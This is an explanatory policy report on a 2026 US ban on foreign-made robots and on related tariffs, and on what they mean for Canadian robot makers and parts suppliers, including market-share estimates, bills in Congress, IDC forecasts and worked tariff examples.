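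The determination cites three incidents. In April 2025, security researchers reported what appeared to be a pre-installed backdoor, or hidden means of access, in Chinese robot dogs. In September 2025, a flaw in certain humanoids let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby, which might have allowed an attack to spread between them. According to K&L Gates, public reports linked that flaw to the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. In early 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live camera feeds and maps of people's homes. K&L Gates puts the number at up to 7,000 but does not name the manufacturer.

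At least two of the three incidents therefore involve Chinese products, and neither The Decoder nor K&L Gates mentions a Canadian product. Only the apparent backdoor suggests that someone deliberately built in secret access. The other two could be ordinary programming mistakes, which are common in robotics. In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive (2026) found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from several manufacturers, including SoftBank of Japan, Universal Robots of Denmark, UBTECH of China and Rethink Robotics of the United States.

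### How much of the market China holds

News reports on the ban cite China's share of the humanoid market more often than any other figure, but estimates of it range from about 80 to 95 percent. Digital Watch's *Europe risks falling behind in the global robotics race* reports that 87 percent of the humanoids delivered in 2025 were made in China. *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) gives 80 to 90 percent for all humanoids shipped up to July 2026. In August, Smith used a figure of about 85 percent.

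Even the market research firm IDC has published two different figures for China's share of global shipments. Its *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) put the share at 82 percent on August 17. On October 23, Ganglani reported an IDC figure of roughly 95 percent for Chinese vendors. The two figures may cover different periods, and shares can change quickly because the market is growing fast. IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with 18,500 in all of 2025.

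These figures support the concern about dependence on China, at least for humanoids. They provide little evidence about warehouse or cleaning robots, which matter more to Canadian exporters. They are also no reason to avoid Canadian suppliers, since a buyer worried about relying on one dominant country would normally want more suppliers elsewhere.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, distinguished between allied and Chinese suppliers in a comment to the Commerce Department on industrial robots. It attributed the US trade deficit in these robots mainly to decades of specialization by close allies and to foreign investment. Its security concern was that cheaper Chinese robots would displace traditional suppliers such as Germany and Japan.

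### Two robots from the same factory

Suppose an Ontario factory builds two warehouse robots, one with a Chinese control board, motors and batteries, and the other with only Canadian and American parts.

If China stopped exporting motors, the factory could no longer build the first robot, and its American customers would soon run short of spares. Final assembly in Ontario does not reduce that risk. The second robot is safer, but a motor built in Ontario may well contain Chinese rare-earth permanent magnets. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that China makes more than 90 percent of the world's supply of these magnets.

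The second robot still makes its American buyers dependent on a foreign factory. A strike or bankruptcy could interrupt supply, just as it could at a factory in Michigan, and so could a dispute between the US and Canadian governments. But the agencies' argument was about countries that have cut off supplies for political reasons. Applying that argument to Canada requires either evidence that Canada might do the same or the view that any foreign source is too risky.

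A robot's control board is a greater hacking risk than a simple motor, which cannot record a conversation. A board that runs its supplier's code might give an attacker access to the robot. ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) quotes the agencies' concern that US users have "limited visibility" into where a foreign robot's software comes from. A Canadian company that buys a sealed Chinese board may have the same problem. TP7 AI Robotics uses some Chinese hardware, but Smith does not specify which parts, so it is unclear whether they make its robots less secure.

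The second robot could have security flaws too. An attacker might break into the Canadian company's servers and send a malicious update to every robot. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, told ClearanceJobs that users should ask what happens if a robot's vendor or cloud service is compromised. That question applies equally to American robots.

China and Canada differ most in how much control the state has over manufacturers. Robert Little, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that the administration appears to see a risk beyond any single company because Beijing has authority over companies operating in China. That is a reason to restrict Chinese robots as a group, and perhaps Chinese control boards, but it doesn't apply to a Canadian company that writes its own software and runs its own servers in Canada.

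The table adds the Michigan robot from the earlier cost example, with 80 percent American parts and 20 percent Chinese parts.

| Robot | Dependence on China | Possible ways in for an attacker | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Ontario with Chinese motors, batteries and control board | High | The board's code, the company's software | Barred without an exception |
| Built in Ontario with Canadian and US parts | Low, except perhaps for magnets | The company's software | Barred without an exception |
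| Built in Michigan with 80% US and 20% Chinese parts | Moderate | The company's software, and any Chinese part that runs code | Allowed |

Place of production is therefore a poor guide to either risk once Canada is included. The ban treats the two Ontario robots alike and admits a Michigan robot that may be less secure than the second one. (The separate restriction on components from listed companies would stop some Chinese boards, but not all.)

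The date of authorization is also a poor guide to security risk. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a commentary that supports the ban, notes that Unitree's G1 humanoid can still be sold because the FCC had already authorized it. An American factory can buy a new G1, whose manufacturer is linked to the September 2025 flaw, but not a new Canadian model with no Chinese parts.

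### What a security standard would catch

Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, supports the ban but told ClearanceJobs that the government should also assess "what's actually in a device." A security standard could require manufacturers to disclose all remote access, protect updates against tampering, fix known flaws for a set number of years and submit robots to an independent laboratory for testing. Testers would have had a reasonable chance of finding all three flaws the determination cites. They could also reject insecure American robots, which the ban allows.

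Testing can miss tampering, especially in hardware. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that someone could alter a robot on the production line or during shipping. A laboratory might take one unit apart and find nothing, while the next unit contains a modified chip. Buyers therefore have to trust the factory and everyone who handles the product, so the country of production still matters.

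Krell's argument justifies more suspicion of countries whose governments might order such tampering, but it doesn't justify trusting a factory in Ontario as little as one in Shenzhen. A device standard wouldn't solve the supply problem either, because even a secure robot is useless if nobody can get parts for it. A government worried about both risks could test the devices and separately limit dependence on particular countries.

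The published guidance for the exception process sets no technical test that a Canadian company could pass to prove its robot safe. According to *The Decoder*, *The Verge* found that the process concentrates on where companies design and build their robots and on a commitment to US production. *The Verge* also found that it contains no security questions, which is slightly too strong because applicants must disclose where their software comes from and who handles updates.

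### Narrower rules that Washington already had or was considering

The Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule covers cars with software or connectivity hardware linked to China or Russia. A similar rule for robots would not cover the second Ontario robot. The first might need a different control board, but it could perhaps keep its Chinese motors and batteries, because the vehicle rule focuses on the parts through which an attacker could reach the car.

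Members of Congress had also proposed measures aimed at China or at foreign adversaries generally. IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026) describes the American Security Robotics Act, which would limit the federal government's use of Chinese ground robots. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced it in March with Republican Representative Elise Stefanik. The Fox News opinion piece *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen on two battery-powered legs?* called the pending bill "a meaningful first step" and urged Congress to build on it.

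The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, one of two House measures called the GUARD Act, is section 163 of the House's annual defense bill. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, it would stop the Department of War from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, with exceptions for permanently installed industrial systems and assistive medical devices. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, six days before the robot ban. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) described the vote as a ban on the military's use of Chinese robots. By mid-October, the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

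The other bill is the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act, or H.R. 9129, which would use the same Covered List as the ban. National security agencies would review humanoids and four-legged robots, and those they considered a threat would go on the list. The Washington Times (2026) reported that any robot the agencies failed to review within a year would be listed automatically. The newspaper said the review would cover robots from "China or other countries," but Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) specifies robots produced by adversaries.

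H.R. 9129 was still advancing in Congress when the FCC acted. A House subcommittee heard testimony on the bill on July 22, and IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reported three days later that members of both parties were pressing ahead. The FCC's July 28 listing, made without a vote in Congress, covered far more kinds of robots than the bill and applied to robots from every foreign country.

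| Measure | Robots or vehicles | Country test | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicle rule | Networked cars | Link to China or Russia | Import and sale | In force, with software limits from model year 2027 |
| American Security Robotics Act | Ground robots, including humanoids and robot dogs | China | Federal purchase and use | No reported passage |
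| GUARD Act in the defense bill | Humanoids | Foreign adversaries | Military purchases | Passed by the House; no reported enactment |
| GUARD Act, H.R. 9129 | Humanoids and four-legged robots | Foreign adversaries | New FCC authorizations | No reported vote after the July hearing |
| The July 28 listing | Most networked ground robots | Every foreign country | New FCC authorizations | In force |

None of the three bills appears to target robots that Canadian companies make in Canada. The bills might also fail to cover a Canadian robot full of Chinese parts, unless their final wording takes the origin of components into account. The Commerce rule handles that problem better because it applies to a product's components.

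### The case for covering every country

A ban on Chinese robots alone would be easy to avoid if it were based only on the place of final assembly. A Chinese manufacturer could ship nearly finished robots to Ontario or Mexico, attach the last parts there and export them to the United States. A ban on robots from every foreign country also covers robots finished in this way.

Chinese manufacturers already sell abroad under other companies' brands. In Logistics Business' *U.S. Foreign-made Robotics Rules Impact Europe*, Arthur Bellamy, chief revenue officer of the French warehouse-robot company Exotec, says that some well-known European suppliers of warehouse automation include Chinese-made systems in their catalogs. Customers may take these systems for European products, he says. A Canadian brand could conceal Chinese technology in the same way.

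The Commerce model is another way to address rerouting, because it can cover Chinese technology that comes through a third country. It burdens companies by requiring them to trace their suppliers, but the ban's content test also requires them to trace every component.

Supporters have a better argument for the broad rule if the aim is to build an American industry. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that no American company can rationally invest in a cheap humanoid while competing with subsidized Chinese production and Shenzhen's dense supplier network. A protected market would give investors a reason to back an "American Unitree". The foundation also thinks acting early is cheaper than replacing millions of foreign robots later.

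The security argument goes beyond data collection. Requiring robots to store their data in the United States would not stop a foreign manufacturer from disabling them, withholding updates or taking control of them. This is a good reason to think data storage rules would not be enough, but it applies mainly to manufacturers that a hostile government could direct.

The foundation sees the ban's coverage of all foreign production as a sign of industrial policy. Sidley similarly describes the listing as the point when AI industrial policy began to operate through a licensing system. If they are right, Canadian robots are covered because they are made outside the United States, and better cybersecurity wouldn't change that.

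Even so, the foundation leaves some room for allies. It wants the Department of War to publish criteria for granting American manufacturers exceptions while they buy components from "secure allied suppliers" and develop domestic sources. That would help a Canadian company that sells motors to an American robot maker more than one that builds whole robots in Ontario.

Standard Bots, a New York maker of industrial arms, is among the ban's most enthusiastic supporters. Its chief executive, Evan Beard, said that "foreign-subsidized robots" could no longer unfairly dominate American robotics, as had happened in solar power. According to Demaitre, the company had lobbied the White House and Congress for such a measure, and in June it raised $200 million to expand US manufacturing. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the ban, but this kind of investment is also what the ban's supporters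 want.

The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) includes Beard's statement among many others. Several supporters justified the ban by referring to adversaries. Senator Cotton warned against letting "our adversaries" gain a foothold, and the Alliance for American Manufacturing objected to dependence on "a foreign adversary". These are arguments for restricting China, not for applying the same rule to Canada. Others wrote more broadly about foreign production and American jobs, which fits the ban better. The FCC collected only endorsements, so the document can't show how widely the industry agrees.

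The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group for makers of drones and other robots, endorsed the ban, although it had earlier asked for a narrower rule. Six days before the ban, its president urged the House subcommittee to support passing H.R. 9129 and combining "risk-based restrictions" with a national strategy and investment in the US industry (Robbins, 2026).

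Drones are the closest test of whether restrictions create an industry. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, in the FCC's collection, called the December 2025 drone listing "a shot in the arm" for American manufacturers. Stieler sees the longer history of restrictions on the Chinese drone maker DJI as a warning. He told Demaitre that the United States still has no competitive maker of mass-market consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. The drone listing is too recent to settle the disagreement.

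### What American factories may lose

Matthew Lowe of the Calgary company ZeroKey thinks the ban will backfire. He told Smith that if the United States wants more manufacturing at home but makes it harder for factories to get the best equipment, "you're kind of undermining your own goals."

ZeroKey sells to manufacturers, so Lowe has a commercial interest too, but Intel's experience supports his view. According to Ganglani, Intel won a waiver after arguing that its foreign-made guided vehicles had no domestic alternative. The ban had threatened a factory in one of the industries that the US government most wants to expand.

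Researchers and startups may also lose access to cheap new robots. Stieler expects this to slow American robotics work in the near term, because there are no comparable Western models yet. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that researchers and startups can still buy models with existing authorizations and import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing or product development. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has proposed cutting that allowance to 40 for foreign-produced robots. Forty would be enough for most laboratories, and probably for a Canadian startup testing its first robot. Neither allowance covers new robots that a factory wants to use in production.

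### How European manufacturers see it

European companies face the same rule as Canadian ones. Bellamy told Logistics Business that the ban does not immediately disrupt European systems that already have authorization, but that companies should not assume their origin exempts them. He expects the effect to depend on the product, where the company makes it and which authorizations it holds.

He also pointed out that, under the drone rules, the FCC had granted Conditional Approvals to companies including Mobilicom of Israel and AIR6 Systems of Austria and Germany, but to no Chinese companies. Krell told ClearanceJobs in July that no Chinese manufacturer had received an exception for drones or routers, and he predicted the same for robots. Husqvarna's approval in September fits that prediction, but it is only one case.

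If the pattern holds, the exceptions will partly distinguish allies from adversaries, which the ban does not do. Canadian companies, which would need no approval under a rule limited to China, would then have a good chance of getting it. But the Department of War would decide each application at its discretion, and the companies would have to promise to manufacture in the United States.

Europe has no general ban on foreign warehouse robots. It sets safety and cybersecurity requirements and more closely scrutinizes critical infrastructure, public purchasing and foreign investment. Bellamy wants stronger measures against subsidized competition, including limits on market access for products without proof of adequate security or fair competitive conditions. Exotec would benefit from these measures because it competes with Chinese manufacturers. But under the approach he describes, regulators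 would judge a Canadian robot by its security, ownership and subsidies rather than exclude it for being foreign.

### What IDC's forecasts show

IDC has published the most detailed forecast of the ban's effects. Its August analysis compares IDC's earlier baseline forecast with a worst-case scenario in which the ban lasts until 2030. The figures cover household cleaning robots, professional and commercial robots, and humanoids in the United States.

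| Category | Below baseline in 2027 | Below baseline in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |

The 58 percent in the August analysis appears to refer to the number of robots, although reports often describe it as lost revenue, and Ganglani quotes IDC analysts using it that way in October. The August analysis gives a larger loss for humanoid revenue in 2030, at nearly four-fifths. The 58 percent is a shortfall against forecast growth, so humanoid sales could still rise from today's low level.

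IDC also projects that the US will lose more than $6 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and that annual growth will fall from about 13 to 9 percent. The August analysis applies these figures to all three categories together, although Ganglani's article presents them as figures for humanoids.

The forecast for humanoids is poor because IDC expects American manufacturers to remain dependent on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets, and not to reach large-scale production until the end of 2028. A second IDC article, *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026), argues that a rule on where companies assemble robots can't control where the components come from. This understates the ban, which also limits foreign parts through a content test, but a robot that passes the test can still contain many Chinese components.

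The "worst case" may also be too mild because IDC assumes foreign manufacturers will keep their authorized models competitive by updating both software and hardware. Hardware changes need separate permission, and if the FCC seldom grants it, older robots will become outdated sooner than IDC expects.

Other analysts expect a smaller effect at first. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid companies had not yet entered the US market, so they had few American sales to lose. That is hard to reconcile with a 41 percent shortfall as early as 2027, unless IDC assumed in its baseline that many of them would soon enter the market.

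For Canadian companies, the professional and commercial category is more relevant than humanoids. But IDC gives no separate forecast for Canadian, European or other non-Chinese suppliers, and it doesn't say how many it expects to win exceptions. The 43 percent shortfall is for the whole market, and the effect on each foreign supplier could differ. A supplier without an exception could lose nearly all its sales as its old models age, while one with an exception could take customers from Chinese competitors. A supplier that expected 5 percent of the baseline market in 2030 would need about 8.8 percent of the smaller market to sell as many robots.

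## What tariffs on robots and Canadian goods add

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays when a product enters the United States. The seller can absorb it, raise the price or split the cost with the customer, and sales can continue as long as someone is willing to pay. Under the FCC ban, by contrast, nobody may import, market or sell a new foreign-made model without an authorization.

Suppose the hypothetical Ontario company that earns $12,000 on each $40,000 warehouse robot has to pay a 15 percent tariff on the full price. The tariff costs $6,000, so the company earns half as much per robot but stays in business. If the robot is a new model, the ban prevents the company from selling it to private American customers at any price.

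The tariffs also apply to products the ban doesn't cover. For example, a fixed industrial arm made in Canada can already face a 15 percent tariff, and another tariff may follow in 2027.

### The October proclamation on robots

On October 28, 2026, President Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds after an investigation by the Commerce Department. *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department found that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security, and that American companies do not make enough of these goods to meet national security needs.

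The department opened its investigation on September 2, 2025, and had up to 270 days, until May 2026, to complete it, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*. According to the proclamation, Trump received the department's report within the 90 days before October 28, so it reached him no earlier than July 30, two days after the FCC ban began.

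The investigation covered far more than the ban does. It covered products such as robots, computer-controlled machining centers, grinding equipment and stamping presses, according to *New Section 232 Investigation Could Stall Investments in U.S.* from NAM, the main American manufacturers' association. NAM estimated that the investigation could affect roughly half a trillion dollars of equipment and inputs.

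The proclamation sets no tariff for now. It orders the commerce secretary and the US trade representative to negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose and to update the president within 180 days, by April 26, 2027. If the talks fail or an agreement does not work, Trump may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a program to encourage investment in American production. No tariff starts automatically when the 180 days end.

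Stan notes that the proclamation names no country. *特朗普下令美国贸易代表就机器人和机械进口寻求谈判* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, quotes the proclamation as addressing imports "from any country", so it covers Canadian robots, as the ban does. Earlier Section 232 tariffs gave some relief to goods that qualify under the USMCA, the North American trade agreement, but the robot tariff does not yet have a rate to reduce.

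Canadian parts suppliers have more reason to follow these talks than they had to follow the ban, because the proclamation explicitly covers parts. Robert Little, a former robotics strategy chief at the components company Novanta, is particularly worried about the shortage of American sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). That shortage gives Washington a reason to protect new American suppliers, but also a reason not to tax parts that American robot makers can't yet buy at home.

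Trump may negotiate without ever imposing tariffs on robots. 商傳媒 counts this as the third Section 232 case in about three months in which he chose negotiation over immediate tariffs, after wind turbines and commercial aircraft. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis told reporters that the decision shows where policy is heading but should not be read as a robot tariff today. A Canadian company signing a supply contract that runs past April would be wise to agree in advance on who pays any new duty.

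### The metals tariffs that robots already face

Importers now pay a tariff on some robots because the machines contain a lot of steel or aluminum. In April 2026 Trump set a 25 percent tariff on many products made largely from these metals and a temporary 15 percent rate on fixed industrial machinery, according to the Federal Register's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026). The White House's *Annex III* (2026) lists "Industrial robots" among the products at the lower rate. Their rate returns to 25 percent after December 31, 2027.

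On a $30,000 Canadian arm, the tariff is $4,500 today and would be $7,500 in 2028. Some arms may avoid it because, according to the aluminum trade group AEC (2026), the duty on such machines applies only if the relevant metal makes up at least 15 percent of the product's weight. *Annex III* lists industrial robots under steel, not aluminum, so there might be no duty on a 20-kilogram aluminum arm with less than three kilograms of steel. However, steel gears, bearings and motors can easily reach that weight.

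A separate tariff list, the White House's *Annex I-C* (2026), covers mobile machines. It includes electric works trucks with lifting equipment, a category that can include warehouse robots. The general rate is 25 percent, but for Canadian products that qualify under the USMCA, that rate applies only to non-US content, which is the product's total value minus the value of its American parts. The total duty can't fall below 15 percent.

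The Ontario company's $40,000 robot contains $9,000 of American parts. If the robot qualifies under the USMCA and is on this list, the duty is 25 percent of the remaining $31,000, or $7,750. If the company absorbed the full duty, it would earn $4,250 per robot instead of $12,000. At 120 robots a year, its earnings would fall from $1.44 million to $510,000, which is still more than the $384,000 it would make by licensing the design to an American manufacturer.

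A European or Japanese competitor with a robot at the same price would pay $6,000. The June proclamation caps the duty on this equipment at 15 percent for most products from those economies, and Fritz (2026), in *The June 2026 Section 232 metals update*, counts 37 economies with that treatment. A Canadian robot reaches the same 15 percent only when American parts make up at least 40 percent of its value, or $16,000 in this example. The North American formula can therefore leave a Canadian exporter worse off than one in Germany. (Machines whose steel or aluminum is almost all American can qualify for 10 percent, wherever they come from.)

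### Why the tariff depends on how customs classifies the robot

American customs officials put warehouse robots in more than one category, and each category can carry a different tariff. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a Heavy-Load Material Transporter from Canada* (2026) concerns a Canadian-made machine that carries materials around factories and warehouses and chooses its own routes. In May the agency placed it in heading 8709, which covers works trucks without lifting equipment. In a 2016 ruling of the same title, issued to Clearpath Robotics, the agency put a transporter in heading 8704, which covers trucks for carrying goods.

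The agency has put other robots in different tariff categories. In July 2026 it classified an Israeli storage robot as a works truck with lifting equipment (*The tariff classification of a lift and an automated mobile robot*, 2026). In 2023 it placed a South Korean mobile robot in subheading 8479.50, a category for industrial robots (*The tariff classification of mobile robot from South Korea*, 2023).

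The *Annex I-C* formula covers the Israeli robot's category. Some vehicles in headings 8704 and 8709 instead face a separate 25 percent tariff on medium and heavy trucks, according to FedEx's *Implementation of Section 232 tariffs on medium and heavy duty vehicles*. For USMCA goods, that tariff also applies only to the non-US content, once the Commerce Department has verified it. Subheading 8479.50 is not in *Annex III*, so a robot classified there can't count on the reduced rate for fixed machinery.

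A Canadian company can ask US customs to rule on how its robot is classified before shipping it. The ruling has no effect on the ban, because the FCC uses its own definition. Customs can classify a machine as a truck even if the FCC treats it as an advanced robotic device.

### How a tariff on parts can trigger the ban

Moving production to Michigan avoids a tariff on the finished robot but not on imported parts. The tariffs on parts can also make the robot subject to the ban again, because the content test counts duties as part of the cost of foreign components.

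The hypothetical Michigan robot with $15,000 of American parts and $7,000 of Canadian parts has 68 percent US content, above the required 65 percent. The table shows what happens if a duty applies to all the Canadian parts.

| Duty on Canadian parts | Cost of Canadian parts | US content | Result through 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | 68.2% | Passes |
| 15% | $8,050 | 65.1% | Barely passes |
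| 25% | $8,750 | 63.2% | Fails |
| 50% | $10,500 | 58.8% | Fails |

The 15 and 25 percent rates already exist for some parts. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that importers pay a combined duty of at most 15 percent on certain parts imported exclusively to build listed mobile or fixed equipment. Importers can owe 25 percent on the same parts when they bring them in for another purpose. Whether a Michigan factory's robot counts as domestic could therefore depend on the factory's customs paperwork, even if the factory, the suppliers and the robot stay the same.

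If the Section 232 talks end in a tariff on robot parts, more robots could cross this line, and American manufacturers would have another reason to drop Canadian suppliers.

### The 50 percent duties on Canadian goods

A second set of tariffs targets Canada under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets a president tax imports from a country that discriminates against American commerce. If the discrimination continues or increases, the president can also block the country's goods, according to Kelley Drye's *Three New Proclamations Tap into Section 338 Authority*. A block could make Section 338 as severe as the FCC ban.

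On July 20, 2026, Trump used it to impose a 50 percent duty on selected Canadian products over what he called discrimination against American vehicles, alcohol and dairy products. He argued in the White House's *Imposing Additional Duties To Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026) that the duty might spur Canada to end its discrimination against US motor vehicles. The duties took effect on August 22 and covered about $20 billion of goods, according to Xinhua's *Trump modifies scope of 50-pct tariffs on Canadian products* (2026). Canada's retaliatory tariffs on a similar value of American goods followed on September 8.

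Within hours, Trump changed the list and announced import bans on certain Canadian goods starting September 29 (Lo, Townsend and colleagues, *White House Ups the Ante with Section 338 Import Bans*, 2026). On October 23, he changed the list again through the White House's *Further Modifying the Scope of Products of Canada* (2026), effective October 30. It removed 22 tariff lines and added about 100, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026). The additions included carpets, cocoa products, wood panels and air conditioners.

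Neither Newsroom America nor Xinhua names robots among the October additions, but neither gives the full list. The duties could still apply to robots, since those under the motor vehicle proclamation have applied to plywood and now apply to carpets. Xinhua also mentions certain valves, which some makers of pneumatic equipment use. Only the tariff code determines whether a product is covered. According to a note in *Annex I*, a list of products added to the duties, its product descriptions do not define what the duties cover.

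Products on the list face the 50 percent Section 338 tariff even if they qualify as USMCA-origin. That tariff is added to any Section 232 tariff, according to *U.S. Imposes Section 338 Tariffs on Certain Canadian Imports*, a guide by the customs broker GHY. Newsroom America gives the example of a chest freezer, which became subject to both tariffs on October 30. If Trump added fixed robot arms to the list, a 15 percent tariff on them would become 65 percent.

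These duties may not last. A lawsuit against them was before the Court of International Trade in late October.

### Three Canadian products in December 2026

The table shows how the measures apply to three products made in Ontario and sold to private American buyers. The FCC authorized the first robot before July 28 and has not authorized the second.

| Measure | Authorized warehouse robot | New warehouse robot | Fixed arm |
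|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ban | May still be sold, with few changes allowed | Barred without a Conditional Approval | Does not apply |
| Metals or truck tariffs | 15 to 25%, if its tariff code is covered | The same, if it may enter | 15%, if it contains enough steel |
| October 28 proclamation | No tariff yet | No tariff yet | No tariff yet |
| Section 338 duties | 50%, only if its code is listed | 50%, only if its code is listed | 50%, only if its code is listed |

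A tariff raises costs for the maker of the authorized robot, while the ban lowers the robot's price by letting its design become outdated, and each problem makes the other worse. The maker could offset some of the duty by using more American parts, but changing parts is a hardware change that needs the FCC's permission.

The tariff matters to the maker of the new robot only after the company wins an exception. The tariff still belongs in the application, because the Department of War wants to know how the company will pay for its American factory. A company that expects to earn $12,000 per robot while that factory is being built may earn closer to $4,000 after the tariff.

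The arm maker faces the most risk from the Section 232 talks. It still has access to the US market, and a tariff or quota in 2027 would be the first new restriction on its product since the ban. A quota could block some arms from entering once imports reached the limit.

### Whether a trade deal could lift the ban

Canada and the United States were negotiating as the Section 338 duties approached. *Canada-U.S. Trade*, a guide from Canada's small-business federation (CFIB), attributes the three-day postponement of August 18 to those talks. *50 Percent Opening Bid* (Tabor, O'Casey and colleagues, 2026) places the duties in the context of wider USMCA talks.

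Trump could end the tariffs as part of a deal by signing another proclamation. Lifting the ban for Canadian robots would require a new finding from the Department of War or the interagency body behind the ban, and the trade officials leading the Section 232 talks cannot make that finding.

The president oversees all the departments involved, so a political agreement could lead to the necessary finding, but that finding has to concern security. Canadian concessions on cheese or cars would give the Department of War little to cite. The department could more easily justify an exemption if Canada promised to keep supplying robots and parts during trade disputes, or to restrict Chinese control boards in robots built for export. Both promises would address the risks behind the ban, and Canada has a reason to offer them because the October proclamation calls for talks specifically about robots.

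The European Union's experience suggests that favorable tariff treatment does not come with an exemption from the ban. The EU already had the 15 percent rate on mobile equipment when the ban began, but Sweden's Husqvarna still needed a Conditional Approval for its mowers. Because that rate predates the ban, the case is weak evidence of what a government could win by negotiating over robots now.

Canadian companies should check whether any future agreement commits the Department of War to making a finding, and by what date. An agreement that only cuts tariffs would help makers of fixed arms and authorized robots, but TP7 AI Robotics still could not sell its new robots to private American factories.
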